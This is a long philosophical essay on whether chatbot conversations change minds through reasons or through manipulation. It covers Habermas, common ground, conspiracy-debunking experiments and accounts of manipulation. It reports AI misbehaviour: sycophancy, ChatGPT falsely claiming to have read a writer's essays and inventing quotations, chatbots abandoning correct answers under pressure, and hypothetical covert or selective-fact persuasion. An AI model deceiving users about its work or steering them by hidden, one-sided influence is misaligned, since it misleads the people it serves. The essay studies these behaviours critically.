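# Can conversation with AI change minds through reasons? Persuasion, manipulation and the appearance of mutual understanding

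## Reasons, persuasion and mutual understanding: the ideas needed

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous collections of human writing. People use them to get facts and advice, and sometimes to argue. Some people change their beliefs after these conversations, and psychologists and political scientists have measured such changes in experiments. Philosophers have tried to work out how convincing a person differs from merely influencing them. Both kinds of research rely on a few terms, most of them older than the technology.

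Suppose a woman who thinks NASA faked the moon landings tells a chatbot that the flag in the photographs seems to be waving, although the moon has no air. She rates her confidence that the landings were faked at 80 out of 100. The chatbot answers that a horizontal rod along the top edge held the flag out, and that thousands of people would have had to keep the secret for over fifty years. After a few more exchanges, she lowers her rating to 65. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) lists both replies among the claims that chatbots made to Americans who believed in conspiracy theories. In one of the paper's experiments, the average rating fell from 80.5 to 65.9.

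Several explanations fit the drop from 80 to 65. The most obvious is that she learned about the rod and saw that her evidence was worthless. But she might also have deferred to the chatbot because she thinks of computers as neutral and well informed. Perhaps a patient, friendly exchange made her less guarded, or the length of the answers wore her down. She might even have conceded the point about the flag and gone on believing in the hoax for other reasons, so that the second rating overstates how much her belief changed. Costello and colleagues treat all of these explanations as possible and designed their experiments to separate them.

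### Reasons, causes and kinds of influence

A reason for a belief is something that counts in favour of its being true, while a cause of a belief is whatever brought it about. The rod is a reason to doubt the hoax, no matter who mentions it or in what tone. Tiredness might cause the woman to change her mind, but it isn't a reason to. A reason can also be a cause, as it is in the good case, where she changes her mind because of the rod and because she sees what it implies. Trust is harder to classify. Deferring to a source with a good record is often sensible, so trusting a chatbot is not in itself a failure of reason, but it becomes one when someone trusts the chatbot more than its reliability warrants.

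Beliefs also differ from attitudes. Someone who believes that the landings happened takes a claim to be true, and the facts settle whether they are right. An attitude is a stance for or against something, such as a tax or a candidate. People have reasons for attitudes too, but researchers usually can't check an attitude against a known answer, so it is harder to tell whether a conversation left someone better or worse off.

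Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any influence through communication that is meant to change a person's beliefs, attitudes or actions. Rational persuasion gives the listener reasons and evidence that they can inspect and reject. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the listener's reasoning, often with a hidden aim, though philosophers dispute its exact definition. Mentioning the rod is rational persuasion. Telling the woman that only fools doubt the landings, in order to embarrass her into agreeing, is closer to manipulation.

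### Two ways of using speech

The German philosopher and social theorist Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) made a related distinction based on the speaker's purpose. Communicative action is speech aimed at an understanding that both sides can accept for reasons, while strategic action is speech used as a means to the speaker's own end. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* gives the example of a snowed-in road. Neighbours might talk the problem over, find that they all want the road clear and agree to take turns clearing it. A rich recluse who also wants it clear might instead ring the mayor and hint that a campaign donation depends on it. The recluse starts with a fixed goal and looks for whatever will get others to go along with it, whereas the neighbours are in principle ready to revise what they want if someone offers a better argument.

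Habermas did not think strategic action was always wrong. Buyers and sellers act strategically, everyone in the market knows it, and a modern society could hardly function if every transaction required full discussion. Strategic action becomes a problem when it is concealed. Suppose the recluse tells his neighbours that he is worried about ambulances reaching the elderly couple next door, when he cares only about his own drive. His appeal works because the neighbours think he is seeking agreement on a common concern. This is concealed strategic action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* likewise describes the speaker as using language normally while letting listeners mistakenly believe that the aim is mutual understanding.

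Habermas called deliberate concealment of this kind manipulation. Gross (2010), in *Systematically Distorted Communication*, distinguishes it from a second failure of communication, in which self-deceived speakers act strategically while sincerely believing they are not. One of his examples is American physicians who don't notice that drug-company promotion has distorted their prescribing habits. What they say can serve someone's hidden end even though they aren't lying.

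Habermas argued that when speech is communicative, a listener relies on the speaker to vouch implicitly for what they say in three respects, which he called validity claims. If a neighbour says, "Heavy snow is coming, so please clear the road on Saturday, it's your turn," she claims that snow is coming (truth), that the agreed rota entitles her to ask (rightness), and that she means the request as it sounds and isn't, say, trying to keep the listener at home that day (sincerity). The listener can object on any of these grounds, and by speaking the neighbour has implicitly guaranteed that she could back the claims up if asked.

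When someone does ask, the talk turns into what Habermas called discourse. In the sections ahead, "reasoned discourse" means an exchange in which each side gives reasons, is answerable for them and is ready to be moved by the other's. Habermas thought that people who argue in earnest have to presuppose that nobody with something relevant to add is shut out, that everyone has an equal chance to contribute, that the participants mean what they say, and that they agree or disagree because of the strength of the reasons and not because of pressure or reward. No actual argument fully meets these conditions, but they serve as an ideal, and participants who discover a breach have grounds to doubt whatever they agreed on.

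The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections to Habermas's account. A listener might reject an utterance for its volume or style, which fits none of the three claims, and people acting strategically need not be selfish or incapable of stable cooperation. Most commentators also think Habermas failed to prove his boldest thesis, that strategic speech is parasitic on communicative speech. Several still regard the basic distinction as useful, and it seems to survive without the thesis, since one can tell the two kinds of speech apart without settling which came first.

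### Common ground

"Understanding" also has a more basic meaning, and a chatbot's manner bears directly on it. The psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, start from a recorded exchange in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. He stumbles over the last words, so she checks, "have a car?" He says "yeah", and she then answers no. Alan had spoken his question, but he did not succeed in asking it until this check confirmed that Barbara had heard him correctly.

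Two speakers' common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they take each other to share. They add to it through grounding, in which one person presents an utterance and the other gives evidence of having understood it. People never understand each other perfectly, so they settle for understanding well enough for their current purpose. According to Clark and Brennan, speakers ordinarily look for positive signs of understanding as well as an absence of complaints. These signs include an "uh huh", a reply that fits what came before, and continued attention.

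Chatbots give many such signs. They acknowledge what a user says, restate it, and nearly always produce a fitting next turn, but this doesn't establish that they share common ground with the user. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) points out that a model trained on human conversation can perform grounding acts, such as settling on the same description of an object as its partner, through repetition alone. The benchmark therefore uses a puzzle that a person and an AI have to solve together, so that success depends on coordinated action as well as on sounding coordinated. Below, "perceived understanding" means a user's impression that the chatbot has understood them, whether or not that impression is correct.

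Understanding what someone says is also different from agreeing with it. Barbara's "no" shows that she understood the question, and would show this even if she were lying about the car. A chatbot that accurately restates a user's worry gives some evidence that it has registered the worry, but no evidence that its advice is good. Habermas himself faced the complaint that he treated understanding an utterance as if it were already agreement with it.

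### Three questions for any change of mind

Three questions constructed from this material are used to assess the evidence in the sections ahead. Neither Habermas nor Clark and Brennan proposed them as a test, and someone who started from other philosophers might well have drawn up a different list.

*Sensitivity to reasons* is whether a belief moves more for a good case than for a bad or false one. Measuring it lets experimenters test Habermas's condition about the strength of reasons. A single conversation can't settle this, because the woman's belief might have dropped just as far if she had heard a nonsensical argument about flags and moonlight in the same fluent and courteous prose. If so, the point about the rod did not persuade her by being a reason, even though it is one. Showing the difference requires comparing strong cases with weak ones, or true cases with false ones.

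*Openness of aim* requires that the listener know what the speaker is trying to achieve. The recluse with his ambulance story fails this test, and so would a speaker who conceals a good aim.

*Answerability* is the listener's ability to challenge the speaker, hold it to its claims and change its position in turn. It combines the implicit guarantee behind validity claims with the readiness to revise that marks communicative action. Barbara's "have a car?" is about the smallest possible challenge. An accurate leaflet can't respond to a challenge. A salesman can answer questions at length, and be completely open about wanting the sale, without ever being willing to conclude that the customer should keep her money.

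### Where a chatbot's words come from

These questions are harder to ask of a chatbot than of a salesman, because several different processes shape what it says. At its core is a language model, which takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. During training, developers repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit the text it learns from. To write a reply, the program picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and repeats. In *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, Monti (2026) argues, partly from the model's origin in prediction, that a chatbot cannot raise validity claims as a person does, though philosophers can contest this conclusion.

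A model trained only to predict text would just continue documents. Developers therefore train it further, in part on human preferences. People compare answers, and the developers adjust the model to make answers like the preferred ones more probable. Raters reward clarity and accuracy, but they may also reward answers that agree with them. This is one suspected source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy.

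A system prompt is a set of instructions that whoever runs the chatbot places before the conversation, and the user may never see it. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) used one to tell OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to "very effectively persuade" each participant out of a conspiracy theory. They also gave the model the participant's written reasons and starting rating. Participants knew they were talking with an AI, but the researchers had presented it as neutral. In Habermas's terms, somebody was covertly acting strategically, presumably the researchers more than the model, even though the cause was worthy. Changing a few lines of the prompt is enough to change the chatbot's aim. In the 2026 experiments, Costello and colleagues had one version inform people without trying to persuade them, and another persuade them without using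 evidence.

### How experiments measure a change of mind

Participants usually rate a statement, talk with the chatbot and rate the statement again. In the 2024 experiments, participants described a conspiracy theory in their own words, the model condensed it into a sentence, and they rated that sentence from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). They then had three rounds of conversation with the model, which took 8.4 minutes on average, and rated the sentence again.

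A control group is necessary because ratings change even without persuasion. If researchers admit only people with a rating of 50 or more, some will have been unusually credulous that day and will tend to score lower next time anyway, which is called regression to the mean. Researchers therefore randomly assign people to either the persuasive conversation or a control conversation on another topic. In the second 2026 experiment, the control topics were cats and dogs, firefighters or the American medical system. Belief fell by 14.6 points in the persuasion group and 1.4 in the control group. The persuasive effect is the difference, about 13 points.

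Because scales and samples differ, researchers often convert points into standard deviations, which measure how widely ratings spread around their average. Costello and colleagues report this effect as 0.88 standard deviations, which implies that the starting ratings had a standard deviation of roughly 15 points. The result depends on which standard deviation researchers divide by. In their first experiment, belief fell 10.9 points. Starting ratings had a standard deviation of only 15.6, because everyone had to begin in the upper half of the scale, while final ratings had one of 24.6. Dividing by the average of the two gives the reported 0.54, but dividing by the starting figure alone would give 0.70. Percentages can also mislead, since the headline figure from 2024, a reduction of about 20%, is a share of the starting belief and not 20 points on the scale.

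Averages also don't show how many people crossed the midpoint of the scale. After the second 2026 experiment, the typical participant was at 66, still on the "true" side. But 23% of those who had started above the midpoint finished below it, compared with 1.5% in the control group.

Random assignment shows that the conversation caused the difference, but not which feature of the conversation caused it, and so not whether the cause was also a reason. To find out, an experimenter has to vary one feature, such as the evidence or the stated aim, and hold the others as steady as possible.

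Even a well-measured shift in ratings may not carry over to anything else. A person can find an argument compelling and keep their view, or change their view and do nothing about it. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) tracked these separately in 770 Italian adults, who each had four weekly conversations with a chatbot about climate change, health misinformation or maths anxiety. After each conversation, participants rated how firmly they held their initial position and how much the chat had changed their views, then divided an imaginary 100 euros between themselves and a charity. People who began with firm convictions rarely became less firm, yet many participants rated the chat's effect on their opinion between 60 and 90 out of 100.

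Everyone in that study discussed their assigned topic with a model, so there was no control group to show how much of the change the conversations caused. People may also answer politely when asked how much a chat changed them. Even so, the difference between the measures is hard to dismiss. Carrillo and colleagues also cite an earlier meta-analysis, which pooled many experiments and found that AI communicators were about as persuasive as human ones overall, but weaker at changing people's intentions than at changing their perceptions and attitudes.

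## Philosophical arguments on whether a chatbot can take part in reasoned discourse

Habermas left no systematic account of generative AI, so other philosophers have worked out what his theory implies for chatbots. Monti concludes that a chatbot can't be a partner in reasoned discourse, however well it converses. Some philosophers think he uses the wrong standard. Others accept his conclusion but disagree with him about what it implies for conversations with chatbots. Most of the disagreement is about answerability.

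### Monti's argument

Monti starts from the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, the speaker's use of it. Habermas extended the idea to communicative competence, the know-how people need to make claims that others may accept or contest. Monti grants that chatbots perform impressively but denies that they have communicative competence, because he thinks each validity claim depends on a relation between the speaker and a world.

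The neighbour who wants the road cleared stands in all the relevant relations. She shares a physical world with her listener and can check the weather herself, she is on the rota, and she either means her request or doesn't. If a chatbot writes the same sentence, its claim about the snow derives statistically from texts that other people wrote. The chatbot is not on any rota, and on Monti's view it has no inner states that its conduct could match or contradict.

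Monti also argues that chatbots lack agency, which for Habermas includes being able to question and revise the norms one acts on. A chatbot can correct a mistake or change its tone when a user asks, but its developers set its guidelines and often don't disclose them. If they ban a word, Monti argues, the chatbot can't use it and can't contest or revise the ban. He calls such systems "linguistic machines", which give a communicative performance without communicative agency.

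When two people reach agreement by talking, both know that they have come to a conviction together. When a user changes her mind while talking with a chatbot, the chatbot may write that it agrees, but according to Monti only the user holds the conviction. This matters most for moral questions, because Habermas held that people can justify a norm only through actual discussion, not by reasoning on their own. On this view, a user who works out with a chatbot what she owes her family is still closer to monologue than to dialogue.

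### Evaluative language and domination

Monti's political worry is about the words people use to judge their own desires. He takes it from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who argued that people step back from a desire and ask whether it is admirable or contemptible, and that they need a shared vocabulary to do so. If a man asks whether to leave his job and care for his father, one chatbot might answer in terms of burnout and boundaries, and another in terms of gratitude and duty. Each answer would make a different choice look like the sensible one, even if neither contained a false statement.

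Monti thinks value capture could result if a few companies or governments choose the vocabulary for millions of such conversations. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses this term for when someone with rich or half-formed values enters a setting that offers a ready-made expression of some value, and that expression takes over their reasoning. In Nguyen's examples, the expression is typically simplified or numerical. A chatbot could do this more subtly because it adapts its wording to the user. Monti also calls this a risk of domination, which Philip Pettit defines as a capacity to interfere arbitrarily in other people's choices.

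Monti argues that there is a risk, but he doesn't measure users' values before and after they talk with chatbots. The studies he cites find that the values models express vary erratically with language and context. He takes this as a sign that whoever writes the instructions can steer the models. But erratic output also makes one vocabulary less likely to spread by accident, so the danger seems to depend on someone deliberately imposing it. Pettit's definition of domination, though, requires only the capacity to do so, and developers plainly have some of that capacity already.

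### Which premises depend on the technology

The premise about truth depends partly on how chatbots are built. Monti describes systems with no direct access to the natural world, but developers now connect language models to search tools and other software, and many models process images and sound as well as text. When a chatbot retrieves a reading from a weather station before it writes that snow is coming, its claim depends on the actual weather. Monti could answer that the chatbot still doesn't live in the world it describes. That is true, and no tool will change it, because he makes living in the world part of the required relation to the world.

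His premise about sincerity combines having feelings with having beliefs, but a model may have no feelings and still have internal states that work somewhat like beliefs. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, describe an experiment in which Marks and Tegmark found patterns in two models' internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activity along these patterns made the models treat false statements as true, and true ones as false. Researchers disagree about how much to read into such results, which certainly don't show that models have experiences. But the neighbour's sincerity about the snow only requires that she believes what she says. If models have something close enough to belief, researchers could in principle check whether the models' output matches it.

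Monti concedes that chatbots would come closer to reciprocity if they explained their statements better, by showing which training sources bear on a statement rather than producing another plausible paragraph. So far, models' reports about themselves are a weak substitute for such explanations. Fenoglio's *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) summarises work in which Lindsey inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's internal activity and measured how this affected the model's reports about its own state. Lindsey found a limited form of introspection that was highly unreliable and varied with context.

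A chatbot can appear answerable for what it says without being so. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) discusses a conversation from June 2025 in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. She asked how it would know which were best, and it replied that it would read them as an editor would. It called the first one "stunning" without having retrieved it. When she asked whether it was really reading her work, it insisted that it was and cited lines she had never written. Later it apologised and explained that it couldn't open certain links, but implied that it had read the other essays, which was also untrue. ChatGPT responded to every challenge and even backed down, but its account of what it had done was false each time. One conversation with a 2025 product doesn't establish how chatbots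 behave now, but it suggests that counting their apologies and corrections is a poor way to find out.

A chatbot can contest its developers' rules in the sense that it can write a case against one of them. It can't change the rules, but a call-centre worker can't change her script either, though she can complain to a manager or resign. Whether a chatbot can do anything comparable depends on what its developers arrange, so this premise is more contingent than Monti's wording suggests.

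The premise about rightness is different because it depends on social standing. To claim a right to ask for something, a speaker has to belong to a group whose members hold one another to shared norms. People would have to grant a chatbot that membership, however much computing power it had. Monti's conclusion is therefore best supported where it rests on this premise, but the premise is also the least relevant to whether a particular user believed the chatbot for good reasons.

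### Can a chatbot assert anything?

Vouching for a claim involves making one, so part of the dispute is about whether chatbots can assert anything. Williams and Bayne think the case that they can is stronger than it first appears. Developers tune chatbots to give true and informative answers, and people use them because the answers are informative often enough, so informing people is arguably part of the output's function. Chatbots also seem to do different things with words in different contexts. An invented court case is a fabrication in reply to a legal question but acceptable in a short story, and this difference makes sense only if the legal reply presents the case as fact. Chatbots also defend what they have said, give grounds for it and withdraw it if it proves unsupported, which is much of what listeners expect from someone who has asserted something.

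But many philosophers hold that to assert something, a speaker must understand the words, be capable of belief and intention, and keep track of what the listener thinks. Others argue that a speaker can make assertions only if it is subject to the norms of assertion. In Butlin and Viebahn's version of this view, which Williams and Bayne examine closely, listeners must be able to sanction the speaker. This requires that listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Users can keep track of a chatbot's credibility, and training on human ratings arguably makes some chatbots sensitive to this. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that anything is bad for a current chatbot. They compare it to a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough presses of a button for reporting wrong readings,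 which improves the thermometer without punishing it.

One compromise treats the chatbot as a mouthpiece for someone else, like an eight-year-old girl who passes on her father's request when he sends her to buy flour. Williams and Bayne reply that there is no obvious person for whom an ordinary chatbot speaks, since nobody decided to say a given sentence to a given user. Mallory proposes another compromise, in which users play a game of make-believe with the chatbot as a prop. Williams and Bayne think this treats chatbots like calculators and overlooks how much more closely they resemble human speakers.

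Williams and Bayne propose the category of "proto-assertion". When a toddler is asked what she did today and says "zoo!", her answer is more than noise, but it is hard to call it a full assertion, since she may have little grasp of what her listener knows or of the norms she is subject to. Williams and Bayne argue that the ability to assert develops piecemeal, and that the objections to chatbots mostly show that chatbots' abilities are partial. For example, a model trained on text may partly grasp "red", much as a blind person can. Green and Michel, by contrast, doubt that speech acts, such as promising and asserting, come in degrees.

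The graded view seems the more plausible account of toddlers, but it is harder to apply to persuasion by chatbots. Williams and Bayne stress that chatbots and toddlers have different profiles, and an important difference here is that adults don't defer to toddlers on factual questions. They correct a toddler, take responsibility for what she says and expect her to take over that responsibility as she grows up. A chatbot may have far more information than its listener and yet have nothing to lose by being wrong. Its maker can lose customers over errors, which creates some pressure for accuracy, but customers may also leave if the chatbot tells them unwelcome truths.

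How to evaluate a chatbot's utterance also depends on what kind of utterance it is. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) sorts utterances into five kinds, following a standard classification in the philosophy of language. If a chatbot says that it is raining in London, anyone can check the weather there. Listeners can judge advice by whether it serves their ends, whatever produced it. "I'm so angry right now" is harder to evaluate, because it presupposes a mind with moods. A promise needs a speaker that can remember and keep it, and a declaration of war needs a speaker with authority. Listeners therefore have to take less on trust from a chatbot that makes only checkable statements than from one that says it cares about them.

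### Meaning without intentions

Some philosophers doubt that chatbot output means anything. If they are right, the sentence about the rod in the flag wasn't a claim, so it can't have been a bad claim or one that nobody vouched for. Stone and Stojnić present the difficulty as three propositions that can't all be true: chatbot output is meaningful, output is meaningful only if whatever produces it has communicative intentions, and chatbots have no communicative intentions.

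Most of this literature derives from Paul Grice's account of communicative intention, in which a speaker aims to produce a belief in a listener partly by having the listener recognise that aim. Many philosophers think such intentions determine which words a speaker has used and what they refer to. In "That goes back there", for instance, it is hard to see what else could determine which object and place the words refer to.

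Stone and Stojnić argue that chatbots lack communicative intentions because developers train them to produce text that scores well on a model of raters' preferences. This training does not guarantee a preference for getting a particular proposition across to a particular user. They add that retrieved documents, extra software and step-by-step "thinking" constrain what a chatbot writes without giving it an intention to communicate.

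Philosophers who hold that meaning depends on a speaker's intentions, and that chatbots have none, have to deny that chatbot text is meaningful. Bender and colleagues, in the paper that popularised the phrase "stochastic parrots", say that readers project meaning onto the text. Cappelen and Dever instead credit ChatGPT with beliefs, desires and full linguistic agency. Stone and Stojnić deny that meaning depends on the speaker's intentions, using examples from human communication. Suppose a doctor means to text his child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm," but sends the message to a nurse, who then tests a patient at four. The nurse can fairly claim to have followed the message, although the doctor did not intend to tell the nurse anything. Similarly, someone who says "rats" by a slip of the tongue, and so places rats in the cat family, has said something false rather than meaningless.

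They hold that a sound or string counts as a word because of how a speaker's mental machinery selected it and because the selected item traces back, through other speakers, to the word's origin. They argue that language models select words through a comparable process, learned from text that people wrote, while wind that happens to carve "Spain" in the sand does not. Once a word is in use, its public meaning comes with it, just as a chess program makes real moves without intending to follow the rules.

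The human cases don't quite settle the matter. The doctor did intend to communicate with someone, and the slip occurred in the middle of an intentional remark, so a follower of Grice could say that both get their meaning from nearby intentions. The examples show that meaning and intention can diverge, but not that meaning can exist where a speaker has no intentions at all. Support for that stronger claim has to come from the account of word selection. Still, the view has a practical advantage that its sceptical rivals lack, because it lets a critic call ChatGPT's claims to Guinzburg false without first crediting it with a mind. Stone and Stojnić deliberately keep their claim modest, leaving open whether the chatbot itself means or asserts what its sentences express.

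### Real conversation, one responsible side

Denis (2026), in *Conversing with a Conversational Agent*, objects to the common description of conversations with chatbots as simulated. A simulated storm makes nobody wet, but a computer really does multiply numbers. Denis thinks conversation is more like multiplication, because it consists of addressing someone, responding to what they said, challenging it and changing course. In one example, a researcher puts a hypothesis to a chatbot, disputes its objection and receives a reformulated one. After a few rounds, the two are discussing a different and perhaps better problem. The change in the researcher's thinking is real whether or not the chatbot experiences anything.

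He distinguishes this interactional reciprocity, in which each contribution shapes the next, from normative reciprocity, in which each side answers for what it has said. Chatbots have only the first. Denis and Monti therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest, since both place responsibility with people. They disagree about whether an exchange without shared responsibility counts as a conversation, and Denis insists that calling it one doesn't guarantee accuracy. A researcher who catches a chatbot inventing a reference, objects and gets a corrected answer has had a real conversation but still has to check the new reference.

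Fenoglio borrows from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann the idea that communication is complete only when the receiver interprets an utterance, whatever happens inside the sender. He takes from the philosopher Robert Brandom the idea that people take on commitments when they assert things, and that others keep score of whether they are entitled to those commitments. In his account of "asymmetric communication", the chatbot supplies candidate statements and the human does all the scorekeeping. Only the receiver enforces correctness, only humans are accountable, and an output has no standing until somebody takes it up. Fenoglio says this will remain true however capable the models become.

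This description seems odd when a chatbot corrects someone. When the woman offers the waving flag as evidence and the chatbot replies that a rod held it out, the chatbot appears to be the one keeping score. Fenoglio can answer that its verdict has no standing until she accepts it, but this doesn't help anyone judge whether she was right to accept it. He also acknowledges that no behaviour could meet his criterion, because it concerns a speaker's position in a practice. He leaves open whether future institutions might give artificial systems such a position. His claim about ever more capable models therefore follows from his definitions, and experiments could neither support nor undermine it.

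*AI Enters Public Discourse* (Monti, 2024) suggests that humans can act as "moral proxies" for a chatbot. Those who bring its text into a public debate should disclose where it came from and be ready to defend its claims. The proposal draws on Habermas's view that animals take part in human life although humans bear all the duties. Responsibility for a chatbot's words would be spread among company owners, developers, users and people who share the text, but none of them would be responsible in the way they are for their own words.

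This works reasonably well when a councillor reads out an AI-drafted speech, but badly in a private chat, where the only human present is the user whose mind is changing. She can hardly guarantee to herself a claim she has just learned from the machine. The company behind the chatbot is the obvious alternative guarantor, but it isn't there for her to question.

### What a partner adds that a book does not

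Suppose the woman had learned about the rod from a library book. The book shares no life with her, it can't question its publisher's policies, and nothing she says will change it. Yet if she sees that a rod explains the flag, she has changed her mind for a good reason, and hardly anyone would say the reason is worse because she had no one to discuss it with. This is the strongest reply to Monti, because it shows that a belief can be sensitive to reasons even when the source of those reasons isn't answerable for them. So his argument can't establish that people who change their minds after talking with a chatbot do so irrationally.

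Monti could answer that a book has an author who vouched for its claims and had reasons that a reader can try to reconstruct, whereas the reader of a chatbot's text can only proceed as if there were such reasons. This difference matters when the reader has to take something on trust, but much less for the rod, which she can look for in the photographs. A better answer is that Habermas required actual discussion for justifying norms, and a claim about the moon landings is not a norm. A book or a chatbot might help the man with the ailing father see his situation more clearly, but he and his siblings would still have to discuss what they owe one another.

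For Denis, a conversation differs from a book because the next reply can depend on the listener's own objection. If the woman's doubts rest on a detail of the photographs that no author mentioned, the book doesn't address them, while a chatbot can discuss that detail and then respond to her reply. A chatbot doesn't need a lifeworld to improve reasoned discourse in this way.

A human partner who fails to defend a claim may also change her own mind and take the correction into her next conversation. A chatbot's concession usually leaves the underlying model unchanged, so the next user may well get the original claim. The concession is also weak evidence that the user's objection was good if pressure alone can produce it. Stone and Stojnić cite research showing that chatbots frequently retreat from correct answers when users challenge them.

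A chatbot's responsiveness can also make its arguments harder to scrutinise than a book's. A book presents the same case to every reader, in public, where reviewers and rivals can attack it. A chatbot presents its case to one person and adjusts it as she reacts, so it can find a consideration that answers her doubt or one that merely leads her to drop it. People also tend to argue back less with an AI than with another person, so they lose much of the benefit of being able to argue with it. A reader who suspects that a book's evidence is slanted can look up what its critics said, but a chatbot's user has to find opposing arguments herself, and she may well ask the same chatbot for them.

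## Philosophical arguments on when persuasion becomes manipulation

A chatbot that chooses its arguments to suit one listener may be informing her or steering her, and everything it says could be true in either case. Philosophers mostly agree that manipulation differs from rational persuasion, but not on what the difference is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of AI risks, describes manipulation as influencing someone for a purpose without their full awareness or understanding. It notes that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence in practice. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, suspect that there may often be no clear line between the two, and give the selective use of facts as an example.

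### Five true facts

Suppose a town is considering a charge on cars that enter its centre, and a resident asks a chatbot whether the charge would do more good than harm. Of twenty independent relevant facts, ten count in favour of the charge (for example, a similar town got cleaner air) and ten count against it (shops in that town lost trade). Each favourable fact doubles the odds that the charge would do more good than harm, and each unfavourable fact halves them.

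The resident starts neutral, at odds of 1 to 1. If she heard all twenty facts, she would double the odds ten times and halve them ten times, and end back at 50%. The chatbot tells her only five of the favourable facts. If she treats them as a fair sample, she doubles the odds five times and reaches 32 to 1, or about 97%. A chatbot that told her neighbour only five of the opposing facts would leave him at about 3%, and it too would have said nothing false.

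Her confidence should rise far less if she knows how the chatbot chose its facts. Suppose she knows that there are twenty relevant facts, though not how many are favourable, and that the chatbot will report five favourable ones whenever it can find that many. When it reports five, she learns only that at least five of the twenty are favourable. For a favourable fact to double the odds and an opposing one to halve them, each fact must have a two-in-three chance of being favourable if the charge would do good, and a one-in-three chance if it would do harm. There are then almost certain to be at least five favourable facts if the charge would do good, but there is also about an 85% chance of at least five if it would do harm. Her odds should therefore rise only to 1 to 0.85, a probability of about 54%.

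In practice, facts overlap and nobody has a complete list of them. But experiments suggest that facts account for much of chatbots' persuasive effect, so the case is not far-fetched. It also poses a difficulty for every major account of manipulation.

### Hidden influence

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) argue that manipulation is, at its core, hidden influence that subverts another person's power to decide. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they specify that the manipulator targets and exploits vulnerabilities in the person's decision-making. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) raise a possibility that fits this account. A model could identify highly neurotic people and send them frightening messages so that they act out of anxiety. This would probably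 work less well on people who knew why they were getting the messages.

But some manipulation is open. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, borrows the example of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies before a viewing. The buyers may know what the agent is doing and still like the house more. Klenk also cites websites that make cancelling a subscription so tiresome that customers give up, even though they can see what is going on. People also make many ordinary decisions through mental processes they are unaware of, and influence that works through these processes isn't always manipulative. Requiring that manipulation exploit a vulnerability excludes some of these harmless cases, but it doesn't explain how influence that people notice, such as the smell of cookies, can be manipulative.

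Klenk also objects on moral grounds to the view that manipulation must be hidden. If that view were right, exposing manipulation would end it, which suggests that potential victims should learn to spot it, even though regulators might do better to restrain the manipulators.

In the town example, the verdict depends on what has to be hidden. The resident can see all five facts, and the chatbot may even have told her that it supports the charge, but she can't see the fifteen facts it left out or the rule it used to choose. The vulnerability would have to be her habit of treating an answer as roughly complete, which usually serves her well with honest speakers. If that habit counts as a vulnerability, leaving out the other facts is manipulative on this account, and a clear statement that the chatbot is giving only one side would probably make it acceptable.

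### Bypassing reason

Another common idea, which Klenk traces to Sunstein and Wilkinson, is that manipulation bypasses a person's capacity to reason. A chatbot that makes someone feel guilty until he donates to a charity seems to do this, because he donates out of guilt without weighing whether the charity deserves the money.

Klenk again gives counterexamples of both kinds. Peer pressure and charm can be manipulative without bypassing reason, because someone who gives in to friends may have thought carefully about what refusing would cost. People also usually accept a trustworthy person's word without consciously deliberating, and that person isn't manipulating them. El-Sayed and colleagues report a broader version from the bioethicist Blumenthal-Barby, which adds influences that *counter* reason by stirring emotions or desires the person is aware of. This version covers more of the emotional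 cases, but it still assumes that the manipulator needs the victim to reason badly or not at all.

The five facts, by contrast, work only if the resident understands each one, sees which way it points and combines them correctly. A listener who couldn't follow the argument would be harder to move to 97%. The resident's mistake is in a premise about the sample, and the better she reasons from that premise, the more reliably the chatbot's selection of facts determines her conclusion. Breakey (2023) makes a similar point in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, where he compares selective argument with perfume and catchy jingles. He argues that people can pause and think more objectively about a jingle, but selective argument has already affected their thinking.

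### Faulty mental states

In Robert Noggle's original account, as Klenk summarises it in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator thinks are norms of belief, desire or emotion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses Noggle's term "faulty mental state" for the result, which could be a false belief or a fear out of proportion to the danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* imagines Irving, who wants Tonya to choose one course over another. One of his tactics is to draw her attention to something she fears about the alternative and heighten that fear. Irving need not lie, and Tonya may deliberate at length, but he has made her more afraid than he thinks the facts warrant.

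Open pressure is harder for Noggle's account to explain. If Irving makes it clear that he will sulk unless Tonya gives in, she may be right to expect a sulk, and it isn't obvious what mistake she has made. Klenk says that Noggle revised the account mainly to cover cases of this kind. In the revised version, the manipulator intends to induce a mistake.

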